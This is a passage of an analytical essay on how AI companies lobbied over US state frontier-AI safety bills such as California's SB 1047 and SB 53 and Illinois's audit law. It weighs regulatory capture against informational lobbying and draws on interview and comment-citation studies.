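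White House pressure complicates other cases too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, citing Axios, reports that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. If legislators weakened those bills, companies may have welcomed the result without having done anything to bring it about.

Anthropic made 15 requests on SB 1047, and the trade groups made 11 on SB 53. Of these 26, legislators granted nine in full, nine in part and eight not at all. This count gives trivial and important requests equal weight, but it rules out the idea that companies dictated either bill.

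Federal preemption of state AI laws, the largest change any of the companies wanted, failed repeatedly. The ten-year moratorium on those laws collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, according to *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state laws, so the collapse had little to do with catastrophic risk.

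### Capture or expertise?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies this idea to technology law. The argument depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose that weakening a safety law saves five companies $500 million and costs 330 million people the same amount in total. Each company gains $100 million and will pay for lobbyists, while each person loses about $1.50 and won't write a letter. Catastrophic risk makes the imbalance worse, because the people who would die in a disaster don't know in advance that they would be among the victims.

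Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the duty to compensate people for harm. That is a reasonable response to regulatory capture when damages are an effective remedy, but they work badly for catastrophes.

In Stigler's classic version of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits that pattern, but the laws that states later passed do not, because their revenue thresholds put the heaviest duties on the largest companies and spare start-ups. Wei and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, in which capture means a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, whether its rules are too weak or too strict. This excludes bad laws that no company lobbied for and good laws that a company drafted.

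Companies also make accusations of regulatory capture themselves. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for alleging regulatory capture to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues likewise doubt the sincerity of some accusations from companies with an interest in the outcome.

Under the rival theory, informational lobbying, legislators listen to companies because the companies know how developers train a model and what an audit would involve, and legislators don't. Legislators know the companies are biased, but they can still learn from them when a claim is easy to check, when a competitor would contradict a false one, or when a company argues against its own interest. On this account, a bill moves towards a company's position because the company gave legislators useful information.

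These theories predict different amendments. An amendment based on expertise should fix a defect but keep the duty, as Wiener did when he set a $10 million floor for fine-tuning and Illinois did when it wrote rules on who could be an auditor. An amendment that results from capture should remove a duty even when a narrower fix was available. California's deletion of audits and its narrow rule on stolen weights look more like capture, because milder fixes were available for both.

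Industry expertise can also mislead legislators. Congress could check the SIA's doubts about chip tracking against what Google and Nvidia were already doing, but legislators can't make that kind of check when only one company can answer the question.

### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, including one with a group. The experts came mainly from American government, universities and think tanks, with a few from Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

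Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three interviews mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and one economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs", since few newcomers could afford one.

The numbers reflect what the experts believed, and the list they saw may have prompted some answers. The team chose these experts partly for convenience. The interviews ended in the month Wiener introduced SB 1047, before any of the amendments in the first table. The experts' answers are a good guide to where influence might occur, but they cannot show whether it changed those bills.

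In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge examine how companies can use safety work to argue against regulation. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and lobbying to change it, and argue that technical safety measures can also help change the law. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, then describe the same science as too "nascent" for binding rules. OpenAI used that word in a 2023 filing, and Anthropic made a similar argument about SB 1047, calling the field's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Further research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific while binding rules are delayed.

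Yew and Judge's study is conceptual, with no sample and no count of how often companies argue this way. They also say they are not claiming the safety measures are ineffective. The two uses of evaluation aren't strictly inconsistent, because a company can rely on an imperfect test that it is free to replace next month, while a statute might require that test for years.

A fairer way to judge the "nascent" argument is by whether objectors drop it as the field progresses. If no amount of progress would satisfy them, they oppose the rules outright. Anthropic said in 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and by 2026 it supported audits, so it did drop the argument. The CCIA was still asking Illinois to study the feasibility of audits first.

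Tran and colleagues studied what companies submit in writing. They found 40 federal requests for comment on AI that had led to some government response and collected 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they removed duplicates, unusable files and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked the results against a human-labelled set, and used a statistical model to compare groups at equal comment length.

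A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.15 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer, at 0.62 times the business rate. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

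These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research. They are also a little embarrassing for companies that call for "evidence-based" policy. But a developer can describe its own test results without citing anyone, so counting citations misses the private knowledge that is central to informational lobbying. The business group included any company that commented, and AI developers may behave differently from the group as a whole.

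Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether comments changed any rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They suggest that companies have greater advantages elsewhere, citing Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, on the media and Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, on testimony to Congress.

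### Did engagement make the laws possible or make them weaker?

One argument for engagement is that SB 1047, which imposed strong duties, was vetoed, while the weaker SB 53 became law. Companies also found real errors in the drafts. A law that made small developers responsible for models they had barely altered, or that let unqualified people certify a frontier developer, would have been easy to ridicule and perhaps to repeal. Once Anthropic supported SB 53, opponents could no longer claim that no frontier developer could accept such a law. In Illinois, where OpenAI also gave its support, compulsory audits became law.

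Even a weak disclosure law can have more effect over time. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies may help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in a later lawsuit. If so, SB 53 could affect liability without mentioning it, and companies that negotiated the law down to disclosure requirements may find their own policies used against them in court.

Critics can answer that legislators dropped the duties that gave somebody other than the developer a say, namely audits in California and the release ban in New York. Companies then endorsed what remained and could present themselves as supporters of regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar complaint about 2024, when the government relied on industry-centred expertise and much of the industry still fought SB 1047, even though the bill was narrow.

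Agenda-setting would strengthen this criticism, because it shapes a bill before there is a text to amend. When Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, he ended one social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Lobbyists didn't have to remove a liability clause, because Wiener had learned from the veto not to write one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a broader example, the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Companies and governments both make this claim, and a legislator who accepts it will discard the strongest options before anyone asks them to.

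Both sides' arguments depend on what would have happened without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. SB 1047 and SB 53 passed the California Senate by almost the same wide margin, so the concessions weren't needed to win votes there, but they may have been needed to win Newsom's signature. His office has not said whether he would have signed SB 53 with its audits. If he would have, the lobbying removed the audits and California gained nothing in return, but if he would have vetoed it, removing them made possible the country's first frontier safety law.

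Illinois passed an audit requirement less than nine months after California dropped one, which shows that audits were politically possible by mid-2026. But we can't tell from this comparison what would have happened in California without industry's involvement. Illinois had a different governor, newer models had frightened some legislators, and two leading developers had changed their position. The effect of developers' positions is what is in dispute, and there are too few bills to separate it statistically from the other causes.

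### Why companies changed their positions

OpenAI opposed any state law on frontier models in 2024 but supported compulsory audits in Illinois in 2026. Anthropic first resisted enforcement before harm had occurred, then drafted a power to block a model. Nvidia said it could not track its chips after selling them, then began requiring foreign customers to install tracking software. A good explanation of these shifts has to identify something that changed in the meantime.

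The break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, although incidents are the most popular explanation. Growing alarm inside the companies could explain the changes that spring, since new capabilities, including the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, appeared before the break-in. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are sincerely alarmed or find it convenient to appear so.

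Public opinion favours regulation. In Quinnipiac polling from 2026, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI and 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). These figures don't show whether support has grown. If it was about as strong in 2024, it cannot explain a change in 2026. The word "guardrails" may also have inflated the first figure, since few people would tell a pollster they opposed them.

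Companies' earlier spending on compliance better explains the timing. By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had written frameworks for California and signed the European Code, so a similar law in Illinois required little new work. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which spares them new spending and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". This explains their support for disclosure rules more easily than their support for yearly audits. No American law then required such audits, although the Code had already pushed its signatories towards outside testing.

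A developer can support some auditing laws without committing to an audit. California's SB 813, for example, sets up a state designation for bodies that verify AI systems but does not require any developer to hire one. Endorsing a law of that kind is much weaker evidence that a company has changed its mind than endorsing Illinois's law.

The desire for an advantage over smaller rivals explains companies' support less well. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.025% from one earning $20 billion. The larger company would gain an advantage over competitors just above the threshold, but not over start-ups, which are exempt. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which could have given it a similar advantage because the bill's audits would also have burdened the smallest covered companies most. The motive may strengthen a company's support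 without explaining why that support began.

Electoral risk best explains the most recent moves. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement after the Democrats had won both chambers and just before Huang faced the Senate. The CCIA's president played down preemption the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic had moved months before the election, but they could already see that attacking safety legislators was making enemies.

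For OpenAI, the failure of preemption may have mattered more than any of this, because the realistic alternative to federal rules was now a growing number of state ones. A company would then have good reason to ask Congress for rules whether it had become worried about the risks or still preferred no regulation. A worried company could accept floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, while a company seeking only relief from the states would resist it.
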